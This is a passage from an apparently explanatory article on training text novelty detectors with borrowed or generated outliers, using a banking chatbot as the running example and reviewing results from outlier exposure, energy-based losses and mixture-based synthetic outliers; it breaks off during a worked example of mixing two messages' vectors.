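# Training text novelty detectors on outliers, borrowed or written by language models

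## What is a text novelty detector, and why train it on outliers?

A text novelty detector is a program that flags kinds of input that a system's developers did not plan for. It usually works alongside a text classifier, a model that sorts each input into one of a fixed list of classes. In a bank's chatbot, for example, the classifier picks one intent for each message, meaning the action the customer wants, and the chatbot then runs the routine for that intent. The chatbot might have ten intents: account blocked, bill balance, interest rate, order checks, pay a bill, change a PIN, report fraud, routing number, spending history and transactions. Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues (2021) used this list in *Are Pre-trained Transformers Robust in Intent Classification?* to test whether language models detect requests that a banking assistant does not support.

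Suppose the chatbot receives three messages. "I need to change my PIN" is in-scope because the chatbot has a routine for it. "Please freeze my account" is near-scope because it shares the domain and style of in-scope text but fits no class on the list. Zhang and colleagues deliberately left this intent off the list, along with four others that resemble the ones they kept. "How are my sports teams doing?" is far because it comes from another domain. The last two messages are novelties, which are inputs that turn up in use and are not in scope.

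The same request can be a near novelty for one system and a far one for another. The sports question comes from CLINC150, a collection of 23,700 short requests built around an assistant with 150 intents in ten domains. *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (Larson, Mahendran and colleagues, 2019) describes the collection's 1,200 out-of-scope requests as similar in style, and often in topic, to the in-scope ones. Most of them are far novelties for an assistant that handles only banking, since Zhang and colleagues read 100 and found four related to banking.

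A detector can err in two ways. If it fails to flag the request to freeze an account, a customer with a stolen card may receive instructions for reporting a billing error. If it flags the PIN request, the customer sees a fallback message and tries again. Larson and colleagues consider the first error worse.

The task has several names. Strictly, "novelty detection" applies to systems with one known class and "open-set recognition" applies to those with several, but Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues found in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) that authors use the names interchangeably. Papers on text mostly use "out-of-distribution", "out-of-domain" or "out-of-scope" for a novelty.

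### Why a classifier's confidence is not enough

The classifier first gives every intent a raw number, a logit. A function named softmax then turns the logits into probabilities: it raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum. The probabilities add up to one over the known intents, so nothing remains for "none of these". With three intents, to keep the arithmetic short, the messages might come out like this:

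| Message | Logits (PIN, fraud, pay bill) | Probabilities | Largest | Novelty score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change my PIN | 4.2, 1.0, 0.5 | 0.94, 0.04, 0.02 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| Freeze my account | 0.5, 3.0, 0.5 | 0.07, 0.86, 0.07 | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| How are my sports teams doing? | 1.0, 0.5, 0.8 | 0.41, 0.25, 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.59 |

The largest of the three is called the maximum softmax probability. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed it as a simple way to spot novelties. Subtracting it from one gives a novelty score, which rises as the input looks less familiar.

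The sports question correctly gets a high score. The request to freeze an account should too, but it doesn't. Such failures happen easily because softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so logits of −5.8, −9.0 and −9.5 would also give 0.94. A message can fit every intent badly and still get a top probability near 1 if one intent fits clearly better than the others. The exponential function also turns modest gaps between logits into large gaps between probabilities. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average top probability was 91%.

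Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that the problem is more fundamental than the formula. A classifier trained only to separate cats from dogs may confidently label an airplane "dog", because it was never trained to learn features that distinguish airplanes from both. Low confidence means that the classifier cannot decide between known classes, not that the input belongs to none of them. Given an in-scope message such as "there's something odd about a payment", a classifier could split its probability between fraud and transactions, which would make the message look novel.

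Their language experiment used BART, a language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. BART was right on 96.3% of in-scope pairs. With a threshold that accepted 95% of in-scope text, confidence-based scores also accepted more than 95% of the pairs from SNLI and more than 92% from QNLI, two other datasets. The QNLI result is the more serious failure, because the task is different: each pair is a question and a sentence that may or may not answer it. SNLI pairs call for the same three labels as the in-scope pairs, and BART could often answer them correctly.

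Still, a classifier's confidence gives some indication of whether a text is novel. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a classifier to tell positive from negative film reviews and then gave it reviews of other products. A random product review got a lower maximum probability than a random film review 95% of the time. When they trained a classifier on 15 newsgroup topics and tested it on five others from the same collection, the figure was 75%.

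Banking messages show a similar gap. Zhang and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a language model often adapted into a classifier, on five examples per intent. At the same in-scope accuracy of 83.8%, the detector caught 97.0% of far messages and 78.4% of near-scope ones. RoBERTa remained overconfident even with the full training set. It gave "bill balance" a probability of 0.84 for a question about what day a water bill was due, even after the researchers had blanked out the words that the two intents share. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) reports the same difficulty with a quite different score, based on how a model's internal activations change from layer to layer.

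### Setting a threshold

To turn scores into decisions, the developer picks a threshold, and the detector flags any input that scores above it. Choosing the threshold requires only in-scope text. The bank could take 200 in-scope messages not used in training, sort them from lowest to highest novelty score, and set the threshold at the 190th score. The detector would then accept 95% of these messages and flag the other ten. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, likewise set their image detector to accept 95% of in-scope images.

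This fixes the rate of false alarms in advance, as long as later customers write like the earlier ones, but it doesn't guarantee how many novelties the detector will catch. A developer needs examples of novelties for that, and researchers often use some to choose the threshold even when they train without any. Zhang and colleagues, for example, kept novelties out of training but chose the threshold that gave the highest sum of in-scope accuracy and the share of novelties caught, using a development set of in-scope messages and novelties.

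### Where outliers can enter training

An outlier is a training example that stands in for the novelties to come. Developers can put outliers to work in three places:

- They can add a term to the classifier's training loss that lowers its confidence on outliers, as Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, did.
- They can add an extra class, which for the bank would be an eleventh intent meaning "none of the above", and train it on outliers.
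- They can train a separate yes/no head, a small output layer that reads the classifier's internal representation of a text and returns the probability that the text is a novelty.

Abbas, Azmat and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation*, used both an extra class and a yes/no head. The head doesn't change the existing classifier's answers, so it suits a developer who cannot retrain the model or no longer has its data. Adding an extra class requires retraining the whole model, but the model can then learn features useful for both classification and novelty detection. Hendrycks and colleagues found extra-class detectors less competitive than classifiers trained to be less confident on outliers.

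Larson and colleagues ran an early comparison on CLINC150 with BERT, another language model that developers adapt into classifiers. With no outliers in training, a threshold on BERT's confidence caught 52.3% of out-of-scope requests. Trained with an extra class for outliers, BERT caught 40.3% with 100 outliers and 59.2% with 250. A small set of outliers can therefore make a detector worse than using none, while a somewhat larger set can improve it. A separate yes/no stage, also trained on 250 outliers, caught at most 46.5%. BERT's in-scope accuracy with the extra class stayed above 96%. The best classifier in the study caught 66.0% of out-of-scope requests.

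Good outliers also took a lot of work to collect. Only about 69% of the requests that crowd workers meant to be out-of-scope actually were, and someone who knew all 150 intents had to check them. Avoiding this work is a large part of the appeal of borrowing outliers from existing text or having a language model write them.

More recent classifiers still have this problem. In *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?*, Rodrigues and Vas (2026) trained RoBERTa on CLINC150 with 250 outliers and an extra class. It caught 58.1% of out-of-scope requests, about the same as BERT in 2019. They also prompted Claude Haiku, a large language model, with the list of intents and the option to answer "out of scope", and it caught 85.6%. Haiku was less accurate on in-scope requests (89.2% against RoBERTa's 96.0%) and slower, taking a median of 981 milliseconds per request against 2.4. It also cost 25 cents per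 thousand requests, while RoBERTa ran locally with no per-request charge. A small trained detector is still attractive for a busy chatbot that must answer quickly, if better outliers can bring its detection rate closer to Haiku's.

### Terms and measures

A few more terms recur in this literature:

- Auxiliary corpus: an existing collection of unrelated text from which developers draw outliers.
- Synthetic outlier: an outlier that developers make for training, by combining in-scope examples or by prompting a language model.
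- Outlier family: a group of outliers of one kind, such as coding requests or questions about a neighbouring product.
- In-scope accuracy: how often the classifier gives in-scope text its correct class.
- AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve: the probability that a random novelty scores as more novel than a random in-scope text. Chance is 50% and a perfect detector reaches 100%.
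- False-alarm rate at 90% detection: the share of in-scope text that the detector flags when the threshold catches 90% of novelties.
- Miss rate at 95% acceptance: the share of novelties that get through when the threshold accepts 95% of in-scope text.

Papers use "FPR", for false positive rate, for both error rates, depending on which class they count as positive. Hendrycks and colleagues count novelties as positive, so their "FPR90" for text is the rate of false alarms when the detector catches 90% of novelties. Abbas and colleagues count in-scope text as positive, so their "FPR95" is the rate of misses when the detector accepts 95% of in-scope text. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) points to studies that cite one another and switch between the two definitions without explanation. Some papers never state which class is positive, according to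 *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (2023). AUROC avoids this confusion because swapping the classes and reversing the scores leaves it unchanged.

A small invented test shows how the two rates differ. The bank's detector scores 20 in-scope messages and ten novelties:

| Group | Novelty scores, in order |
|---|---|
| In-scope (20) | 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05, 0.06, 0.07, 0.08, 0.09, 0.10, 0.12, 0.13, 0.16, 0.18, 0.20, 0.22, 0.26, 0.30, 0.35, 0.62 |
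| Near-scope (5) | 0.14, 0.19, 0.24, 0.33, 0.53 |
| Far (5) | 0.41, 0.48, 0.57, 0.59, 0.65 |

To catch 90% of the novelties, the detector must flag everything above 0.18, which misses only the novelty at 0.14. Six in-scope messages also score above 0.18, so the false-alarm rate at 90% detection is 6/20, or 30%. To accept 95% of in-scope messages, the detector must raise the threshold to 0.35. Four novelties score below that (0.14, 0.19, 0.24 and 0.33), so the miss rate at 95% acceptance is 4/10, or 40%. AUROC compares every novelty with every in-scope message. The novelty has the higher score in 175 of the 200 pairs, so the AUROC is 87.5%.

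At the higher threshold, all four misses are near-scope messages, so the detector misses 80% of near-scope messages and none of the far ones. The overall miss rate is 40% because the test has equal numbers of each. A test with only far messages would show no misses.

None of these measures reflects how rare novelties are in use. Suppose 20 of the bank's next 1,000 messages are novelties, in the same mix. With the threshold at 0.35, the detector would catch about 12 of them and also flag about 49 of the 980 in-scope messages, so about four in five flags would be false alarms.

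### An open-ended target

Liang and colleagues objected to training on outliers because the possible examples "can be infinitely many". *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) strengthens this objection by proving that no detector can guarantee better than chance against every kind of novelty. A detector gives each text a single score, and different streams of text can produce the same distribution of scores. Suppose four in-scope messages are equally common and all score 0.06. If the stream changes to copies of only one of them, every score is still 0.06, so any threshold flags both streams at the same rate.

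That particular stream would hardly matter to a bank, and the proof doesn't rule out detectors that do well on what customers really send. But guaranteeing that a detector will do well requires some assumption about what customers will send. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) similarly concludes from learning theory that whether an algorithm can learn to detect novelties depends on the distributions of the in-scope text and the novelties.

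Choosing a set of outliers is one way to make the assumption by example. The set is always finite, and Li and colleagues found that an extra class worked only when later novelties closely resembled the training outliers. A developer who trains the bank's detector on sports questions and recipes is guessing that customers' novel questions will be similar, but a customer might instead ask to have an account frozen.

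## How does outlier exposure change a classifier, and how well did it work on text?

Outlier exposure trains a classifier on outliers as well as in-scope text, so that it gives high novelty scores to novelties that were not in its training data. Hendrycks and colleagues introduced the method under that name in 2018 and tested it on text and images. They found that training on outliers could help even when the outliers did not resemble the later novelties. For example, a bank's developer might train a classifier to give low-confidence predictions on downloaded encyclopedia sentences, and it might then do the same on sports questions.

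### The uniform-output loss

The method keeps the classifier's design and adds one term to its training loss:

loss = average over in-scope texts of [−log f_y(x)] + λ × average over outliers of [H(U; f(x′))]

Here f(x) is the list of probabilities that the classifier gives to its k classes, and y is the correct class. The first term is the ordinary classification loss, which is small when the correct class gets a high probability. The second term is the cross-entropy from the uniform distribution U, in which every class has probability 1/k, to the classifier's output on an outlier:

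H(U; f(x′)) = −(1/k) × [log f_1(x′) + … + log f_k(x′)]

With three classes, an output of (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) on an outlier gives a loss of −(ln 0.90 + ln 0.05 + ln 0.05)/3, or about 2.03. A uniform output gives the lowest possible loss, ln 3, or about 1.10. In the bank example, the output for "Please freeze my account" was (0.07, 0.86, 0.07), which would give a loss of about 1.82 if the message were an outlier. The output for the sports question was already fairly even and would give a loss of 1.12, so training on that question would change little.

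The slope of the outlier term with respect to each logit is that class's probability minus 1/k. For the output (0.90, 0.05, 0.05), the slopes are 0.57, −0.28 and −0.28, so a training step lowers the first logit and raises the other two. Training on an in-scope text instead raises the logit of its correct class relative to the rest. To keep both terms low, the network has to represent outliers differently from in-scope text. Some of the features that separate encyclopedia sentences from banking messages may also separate sports questions from banking messages, but the loss doesn't guarantee this.

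The weight λ sets how much the outliers count in training. Hendrycks and colleagues used 1.0 for text and 0.5 for images, and these values had a negligible effect on in-scope accuracy. They mostly trained a finished classifier a little further with outliers. Including outliers from the start took longer but worked better on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. It reduced the false-alarm rate at 95% detection from 9.5% to 6.2% and the classification error from 5.3% to 4.3%.

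After training, the detector can still use one minus the largest probability as its novelty score. Cross-entropy to the uniform distribution works better because it takes every class into account and matches what the classifier learned to do. On an image classifier with 200 classes, switching to this score alone cut the false-alarm rate at 95% detection from 14.0% to 7.5%.

### The 2018 text experiments

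Hendrycks and colleagues trained three text classifiers. The first sorted documents from 20 Newsgroups, a collection of about 20,000, into 20 topics. The second sorted the 5,952 questions in TREC into 50 types. The third labelled film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) as positive or negative. Each was a two-layer GRU, a small network that reads a text one word at a time. They trained each classifier for five passes over its data, then trained a copy for two more passes with outliers.

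The outliers came from WikiText-2, a corpus of Wikipedia articles. The researchers treated each sentence as one example and filtered out low-quality sentences. They then tested the detectors on ten other corpora that had played no part in training or tuning, with one novelty for every five in-scope texts. The table gives false-alarm rates at 90% detection, before and after outlier exposure, in percent:

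| Test corpus | 20 Newsgroups | TREC | SST |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (short statements) | 38.2 → 12.5 | 18.2 → 4.2 | 57.3 → 33.4 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 45.0 → 18.6 | 49.6 → 0.6 | 83.1 → 32.6 |
| Multi30K (image captions) | 54.5 → 3.2 | 44.2 → 0.3 | 81.3 → 33.0 |
| WMT16 (English side of a translation test) | 45.8 → 2.0 | 50.7 → 0.2 | 76.0 → 17.1 |
| Yelp (restaurant reviews) | 45.9 → 3.9 | 50.9 → 0.4 | 82.0 → 11.3 |
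| Web Treebank: answers | 36.1 → 1.2 | 45.7 → 0.9 | 72.6 → 33.6 |
| Web Treebank: emails | 31.9 → 1.4 | 36.8 → 0.4 | 68.1 → 26.5 |
| Web Treebank: newsgroups | 41.7 → 1.8 | 44.3 → 0.3 | 73.8 → 27.2 |
| Web Treebank: reviews | 40.7 → 1.7 | 46.1 → 0.4 | 79.6 → 41.4 |
| Web Treebank: weblogs | 44.5 → 2.4 | 50.1 → 0.2 | 74.8 → 17.2 |
| **Mean** | **42.4 → 4.9** | **43.5 → 0.8** | **74.9 → 27.3** |

Mean AUROC rose from 82.7% to 97.7% on 20 Newsgroups, from 82.1% to 99.3% on TREC and from 61.6% to 89.3% on SST. The paper's appendix gives 25.3% as the final SST mean, but its ten rows average 27.3%. The AUROC listed beside the 25.3% is 90.07%, which matches a separate run with a different outlier corpus, so the authors may have copied the mean from that run.

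To catch nine in ten novelties, the original newsgroup classifier had to flag more than two in five in-scope posts. After outlier exposure, it had to flag one in 20. The sentiment classifier also improved a lot, but it still flagged more than a quarter of in-scope reviews.

Most of the test corpora, however, were very different from the in-scope text. Image captions and emails, for example, have little in common with TREC questions. None of the ten corpora consisted of classes held out from the in-scope collection, although Hendrycks and Gimpel had run such a test with newsgroup topics two years earlier.

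The IMDB result on SST is also odd. Both corpora contain film reviews, so the sentiment classifier could handle many IMDB reviews well. Before outlier exposure it barely told the two corpora apart (54.3% AUROC), which seems reasonable. Afterwards AUROC reached 85.9%, which counts as success in this experiment. The detector had probably learned to recognise where a review came from, which would be a nuisance for a developer who wanted a classifier for all film reviews.

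The image experiments did include novelties close to the training classes. One classifier sorted photographs into 365 kinds of scene and was tested on Places69, which contains 69 other kinds. Outlier exposure didn't help on Places69, where the false-alarm rate at 95% detection went from 87.3% to 87.5%. On photographs of house numbers, it reduced the same classifier's rate from 19.9% to 0.0%.

Outlier exposure also hardly helped with another close pair, when a classifier for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, had to detect the ten classes of CIFAR-10 (75.4% to 75.7% AUROC). But when a CIFAR-10 classifier had to detect CIFAR-100 images, the false-alarm rate fell from 43.5% to 28.0%. So a gain is less likely when the new classes are close to the known ones, but still possible. The Places69 result is the worrying one for the bank, because a request to freeze an account resembles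 the known intents much as a new kind of scene resembles the known scenes.

### Outlier exposure without classes

Some systems have no classes to spread the probability over. For these, Hendrycks and colleagues tested a version that uses a language model as the detector. The model gives each next word a probability, and the novelty score is the average of −log2 of that probability, in bits per word. Text that the model predicts badly gets a high score.

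The outlier term trains the model to assign equal probability to every word in its vocabulary when the input is an outlier. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, this gives a loss of about 13.3 bits per word, far higher than a competent model's loss on familiar text.

The in-scope text was the Penn Treebank, a standard language-modelling corpus. WikiText-2 again supplied the outliers, and the five parts of the English Web Treebank were the novelties. The detector scored each 70-word passage separately. Context from earlier passages would have made the task much easier. Outlier exposure reduced the mean false-alarm rate at 90% detection from 48.5% to 1.0%.

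A second model, which predicted characters instead of words, did much worse. Its false-alarm rate fell only from 99.0% to 89.4%, and on weblogs it stayed at 100%. Its mean AUROC rose from 77.5% to 86.3%, which looks respectable, but the detector would still flag nearly everything at this threshold.

### Which outliers worked

The exact source of the outliers made little difference in the SST experiment. Hendrycks and colleagues got a mean AUROC of 89.3% with WikiText-2, which consists of Wikipedia articles, and 90.1% with Project Gutenberg books, which are very different in style.

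The variety of outliers mattered more than their number, at least for images. The researchers trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with outliers from 10, 30 or 50 classes of CIFAR-100. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which accounts for how rare novelties are and is higher when more of a detector's flags are correct. It rose from 78.5% with 10 outlier classes to 85.1% with 30, but only to 85.3% with 50. The main image experiments drew on a collection of 80 million web images, but 50,000 of them worked almost as well.

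Outliers can also be too easy to recognise. If the bank's customers type short messages in lower case, while the outliers are long sentences with capital letters and full stops, the classifier can lower its loss by becoming unsure about anything long and well punctuated. It would still give a confident answer to "Please freeze my account", which is short and has no full stop.

Hendrycks and colleagues saw this problem in their text experiments, where making the outliers look more like in-scope text improved detection significantly. For the character-level language model, for example, they lowercased WikiText-2 and removed characters that never occur in the Penn Treebank. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes the same weakness in image detectors, which tend to overfit the differences between datasets when the outliers come from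 a different dataset.

Hendrycks and colleagues tried giving extra weight to the outliers that the classifier handled worst. This improved detection of the hardest novelties but made detection of random noise slightly worse. A bank that trained its detector only on near-scope requests might likewise make it worse at detecting gibberish.

#### Early generated outliers

Developers can also generate outliers, and an early way to do so was with a generative adversarial network, or GAN. A GAN consists of a generator, which produces examples, and a second network, which learns to tell them from real ones. Kimin Lee and colleagues had adapted the idea to produce images near a classifier's decision boundary, and had trained the classifier to be unsure about them. Hendrycks and colleagues compared these outliers with real web images:

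| In-scope images | No outliers | GAN outliers | GAN outliers, then real ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: false-alarm rate at 95% detection | 32.3% | 37.3% | 11.8% |
| CIFAR-10: AUROC | 88.1% | 89.6% | 97.2% |
| CIFAR-100: false-alarm rate at 95% detection | 66.6% | 66.2% | 49.0% |
| CIFAR-100: AUROC | 67.2% | 69.3% | 77.9% |

The real images clearly provided a benefit that the GAN images had not. The comparison was slightly unfair to the GAN method, though, because Lee and colleagues had tuned it separately for each kind of novelty, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues used the default settings throughout so that every test set would be new to the classifier. They left text out of the comparison because these GANs could not generate it reliably.

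Text generators soon improved. In *Out-of-domain Detection for Natural Language Understanding in Dialog Systems*, Zheng, Chen and Huang (2019) generated as many artificial requests as they had in-scope ones and trained a classifier to give the artificial ones low-confidence predictions. The classifier beat every method they compared it with on two datasets, without losing accuracy on in-scope requests. An older GAN method, which generated numerical features instead of sentences, did only slightly better than chance.

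Early text GANs usually produced a numerical representation of a sentence and needed another network to turn it into words. *OodGAN* (Marek and Auvray, 2021) generated the words directly. It reported relative improvements in FPR95 of 67% on one collection of assistant requests and 28% on another, over the previous best results. The poor results with GAN images in 2018 therefore apply to one generator and are little evidence about the outliers that better generators can write.

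### The energy-margin loss

The main variant of outlier exposure uses a different score. Softmax discards the overall level of the logits. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that keeps it, called the energy:

E(x) = −log [e^(z_1) + … + e^(z_k)]

where z_1 to z_k are the logits. High logits give a low energy, and a high energy suggests a novelty. The energies for the bank's messages, plus an invented one with the PIN request's logits lowered by ten, are:

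| Message | Logits (PIN, fraud, pay bill) | Largest probability | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change my PIN | 4.2, 1.0, 0.5 | 0.94 | −4.26 |
| Freeze my account | 0.5, 3.0, 0.5 | 0.86 | −3.15 |
| How are my sports teams doing? | 1.0, 0.5, 0.8 | 0.41 | −1.89 |
| Invented message | −5.8, −9.0, −9.5 | 0.94 | 5.74 |

The invented message has the same largest probability as the PIN request but a much higher energy.

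A developer can compute the energy for any existing classifier. Liu and colleagues did this for a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 and averaged the results over six sets of novel images. When the threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar images, the miss rate for novel images was 33.0% using the energy, compared with 51.0% using the largest probability.

They argue that energy is also a better score in theory, because it tracks how common an input is in the training data. However, adding the same number to all the logits for a text changes its energy without changing the probabilities, and therefore without changing the ordinary classification loss. Ordinary training therefore doesn't directly determine the overall level of the logits, though that level is often informative.

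The energy-margin loss does fix it. Liu and colleagues add two terms to the classification loss:

average over in-scope texts of [max(0, E(x) − m_in)²] + average over outliers of [max(0, m_out − E(x′))²]

The developer chooses the two margins, with m_in below m_out. Suppose they are −8 and −5. An in-scope message with an energy of −7 has a loss of (−7 + 8)² = 1, and an outlier with the same energy has a loss of (−5 + 7)² = 4. Training lowers the in-scope message's energy and raises the outlier's. Once an in-scope message's energy is below −8 or an outlier's is above −5, its loss is zero and it no longer affects training through these terms. The uniform-output loss continues to affect training until the output is perfectly even.

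Liu and colleagues compared the two losses on images, with the same outliers and training schedule:

| Training | CIFAR-10: miss rate at 95% acceptance | CIFAR-10: classification error | CIFAR-100: miss rate at 95% acceptance | CIFAR-100: classification error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No outliers, energy score | 33.0% | 5.2% | 73.6% | 24.0% |
| Uniform-output loss | 8.5% | 5.3% | 58.1% | 24.3% |
| Energy-margin loss | 3.3% | 4.9% | 47.6% | 24.6% |

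With the energy-margin loss, the classifier detected more novelties on both datasets, and classification changed little. The loss requires a developer to choose two margins. The paper appears to have swapped the candidate ranges for these, listing −3 to −7 for in-scope images and −15 to −27 for outliers, although the in-scope margin must be the lower one.

### Results on pretrained transformers

The text classifiers of 2018 learned from at most about 12,000 labelled examples. Developers now usually start from a pretrained transformer such as BERT or RoBERTa, which has learned from a very large body of general text. Starting from such a model makes a better detector even without outliers. *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues, 2020) found that pretrained transformers detected novelties more effectively than earlier text models, many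 of which were often worse than chance. Outliers therefore have less room to help than they did in 2018.

Pretraining can greatly improve novelty detection on images. With CIFAR-100 in scope and CIFAR-10 novel, web outliers had raised AUROC only from 75.4% to 75.7%. *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan, 2021) reports 96% on the same pair with a pretrained transformer and no outliers. Adding one training image from each novel class raised this to 98.7%, and adding ten from each raised it to 99.5%. But those outliers came from the same classes as the test novelties, so the last two figures apply only to a developer who already knows which novelties to expect.

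#### Wikipedia sentences and BERT

Ouyang, Ye and colleagues (2021), in *Energy-based Unknown Intent Detection with Data Manipulation*, came close to repeating the original text recipe on a modern classifier. They trained BERT on the CLINC150 assistant requests and used 14,750 Wikipedia sentences as outliers with the energy-margin loss. They also made 15,000 near-scope outliers by replacing the words in each request that carried its intent. The paper doesn't specify which class its FPR95 counts as positive, but lower is better either way:

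| Score and outliers | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Energy, no outliers | 14.3% | 96.7% |
| Energy, Wikipedia sentences | 17.0% | 96.1% |
| Energy, near-scope outliers | 11.4% | 97.3% |
| Largest probability, no outliers | 16.4% | 95.5% |
| Largest probability, near-scope outliers | 11.8% | 97.2% |

The Wikipedia sentences made the detector worse, even with the best of several settings. Ouyang and colleagues think this happened because the sentences had little to do with the requests. The result fits the earlier finding about easy cues, since encyclopedia sentences look nothing like requests to an assistant, while the novelties in CLINC150 are also requests.

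The last row shows results for a loss that pushes the classifier's outputs on outliers towards a uniform distribution, much as the original method does. With the same near-scope outliers, it scored within half a point of the energy-margin loss. On this dataset, changing the outliers made far more difference than changing the loss.

#### Separating outliers inside the model

Kim, Jung and colleagues (2023) compared losses on RoBERTa in *Pseudo Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection using Pretrained Transformers*. They made outliers by masking important words of in-scope texts. They scored novelty by Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a text's internal representation lies from the nearest class, allowing for how spread out the classes are.

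On a smaller version of CLINC150, AUROC was 96.8% without outliers and 96.9% with a uniform-output loss. It was 97.5% with a contrastive loss, which pulls representations of the same class together and pushes those of different classes apart, with the outliers treated as a separate class.

The differences were much larger when film reviews were in scope and Yelp reviews were novel: 64.6% without outliers, 85.7% with the uniform-output loss and 92.8% with the contrastive loss. Kim and colleagues suggest that the uniform-output loss helps less because it constrains only the output, not the representation they used to compute the distance. With the contrastive loss, in-scope accuracy changed by less than one percentage point on each of their six datasets.

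#### Costs and limits on images

A classifier trained with outliers can be accurate on ordinary in-scope inputs but less accurate when those inputs change in appearance. Li and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with outliers and tested it on images of the same ten classes whose appearance had changed. Its accuracy was more than 10% lower than that of a classifier trained without outliers. Detection improved on most sets of images from new classes, but not on handwritten digits. The experiment didn't involve text or a pretrained transformer, but a chatbot's detector trained to reject unfamiliar text may also reject a familiar request in unfamiliar wording.

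Borrowing outliers from the same source as the in-scope data removes easy cues, but detection remains hard. *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports a test with 100 classes from the image collection ImageNet in scope and 800 others as outliers. Standard outlier exposure had an FPR95 of 69.2% and an AUROC of 85.8%. The paper's method lowered FPR95 to 63.6% but also lowered AUROC to 80.8%. The comparison includes no classifier trained without outliers, so it does not show how much the outliers helped.

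#### Web text and a summariser

The best recent results on text come from a summariser, which has no classes. In *AP-OOD*, Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) used PEGASUS, a pretrained transformer, to summarise BBC news articles. They left the summariser unchanged and trained separate detectors on its internal representations, using 100,000 in-scope articles and up to 10,000 outliers from C4, a large crawl of the web. The novelties were articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, articles from 38 other news publications, Reddit posts and casual dialogues.

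Earlier detectors often average the representations of all the words in a text, which can hide the unusual ones. AP-OOD instead learns which words to weight more heavily and computes a squared distance d² between the text and the in-scope data. In training with outliers, an in-scope text adds d² to the loss, and an outlier adds −log(1 − e^(−d²)) times a weight. Before weighting, an outlier at d² = 0.1 adds 2.35 and one at d² = 3 adds 0.05, so training moves outliers away from the in-scope text.

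| Detector | Mean miss rate at 95% acceptance | On CNN and Daily Mail articles |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance, no outliers | 39.7% | 92.2% |
| AP-OOD, no outliers | 4.7% | 12.9% |
| Yes/no classifier, 10,000 outliers | 1.0% | 1.8% |
| AP-OOD, 10,000 outliers | 0.1% | 0.05% |

A plain yes/no classifier trained with outliers beat the most elaborate detector trained without them. The "no outliers" version of AP-OOD used some C4 text to choose its settings, but not to train. For Reddit posts and dialogues, eight outliers were enough for near-perfect detection with most of the methods.

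Broad web text helped here but hurt on CLINC150, probably because the two tests used different kinds of novelty. A story from another publisher differs from a BBC article in source and house style, and C4 contains plenty of news from other publishers. An unsupported request in CLINC150, however, looks much like a supported one, and Wikipedia contains hardly any requests. The training also differed, because Hofmann and colleagues left the summariser unchanged while Ouyang and colleagues retrained the classifier.

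Hofmann and colleagues say the choice of outliers is crucial because it shapes the boundary between what the detector accepts and what it flags. They add that a few test corpora cover only a small part of the text a system might receive, so even a miss rate of 0.1% may not hold for other kinds of novel text.

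## Can outliers be made from the in-scope examples themselves?

Borrowed sentences are often too easy to recognise. The bank's own training messages already have the right style and vocabulary, so a developer can try to build outliers from them. Ouyang and colleagues and Kim and colleagues did this by replacing or masking important words. Another method combines the numerical representations of two in-scope messages, so it needs no new text. On CLINC150 these mixtures worked far better than borrowed sentences alone. However, some mixtures overlap with known intents, and none can represent a message that is far from every known intent.

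### Mixing two messages

Zhan, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-Scope Intent Detection with Self-Supervision and Discriminative Training*, expected some novelties to lie close to the known intents and others far away. They made mixtures to stand for the close ones and borrowed sentences to stand for the far ones. Their method has five steps:

1. BERT turns each in-scope message into a vector, which is a list of 768 numbers.
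2. The training program picks two messages with different intents, whose vectors are h_α and h_β, and a random number θ between 0 and 1. The mixture is θ × h_β + (1 − θ) × h_α.
3. The mixture becomes a training example for the extra class, "none of the above".
4. Sentences from public datasets go into the extra class too. The researchers took about half a million from SQuAD 2.0 (a question-answering dataset), Yelp and IMDB.
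5. A small network learns to sort all these vectors into the known intents and the extra class, and BERT continues to train along with it.

Each training batch had roughly one borrowed sentence and four mixtures for every in-scope message. After training, the chatbot flags a message if the extra class gets the highest probability, so the developer doesn't have to choose a threshold.

To see what a mixture looks like, suppose that BERT produced two numbers instead of 768. A PIN message is at (0, 4) and a fraud message is at (6, 0). With θ = 0.25 on the fraud message, the mixture is

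0.25 × (6, 0) + 0.75 × (0, 4) = (1.5, 3).

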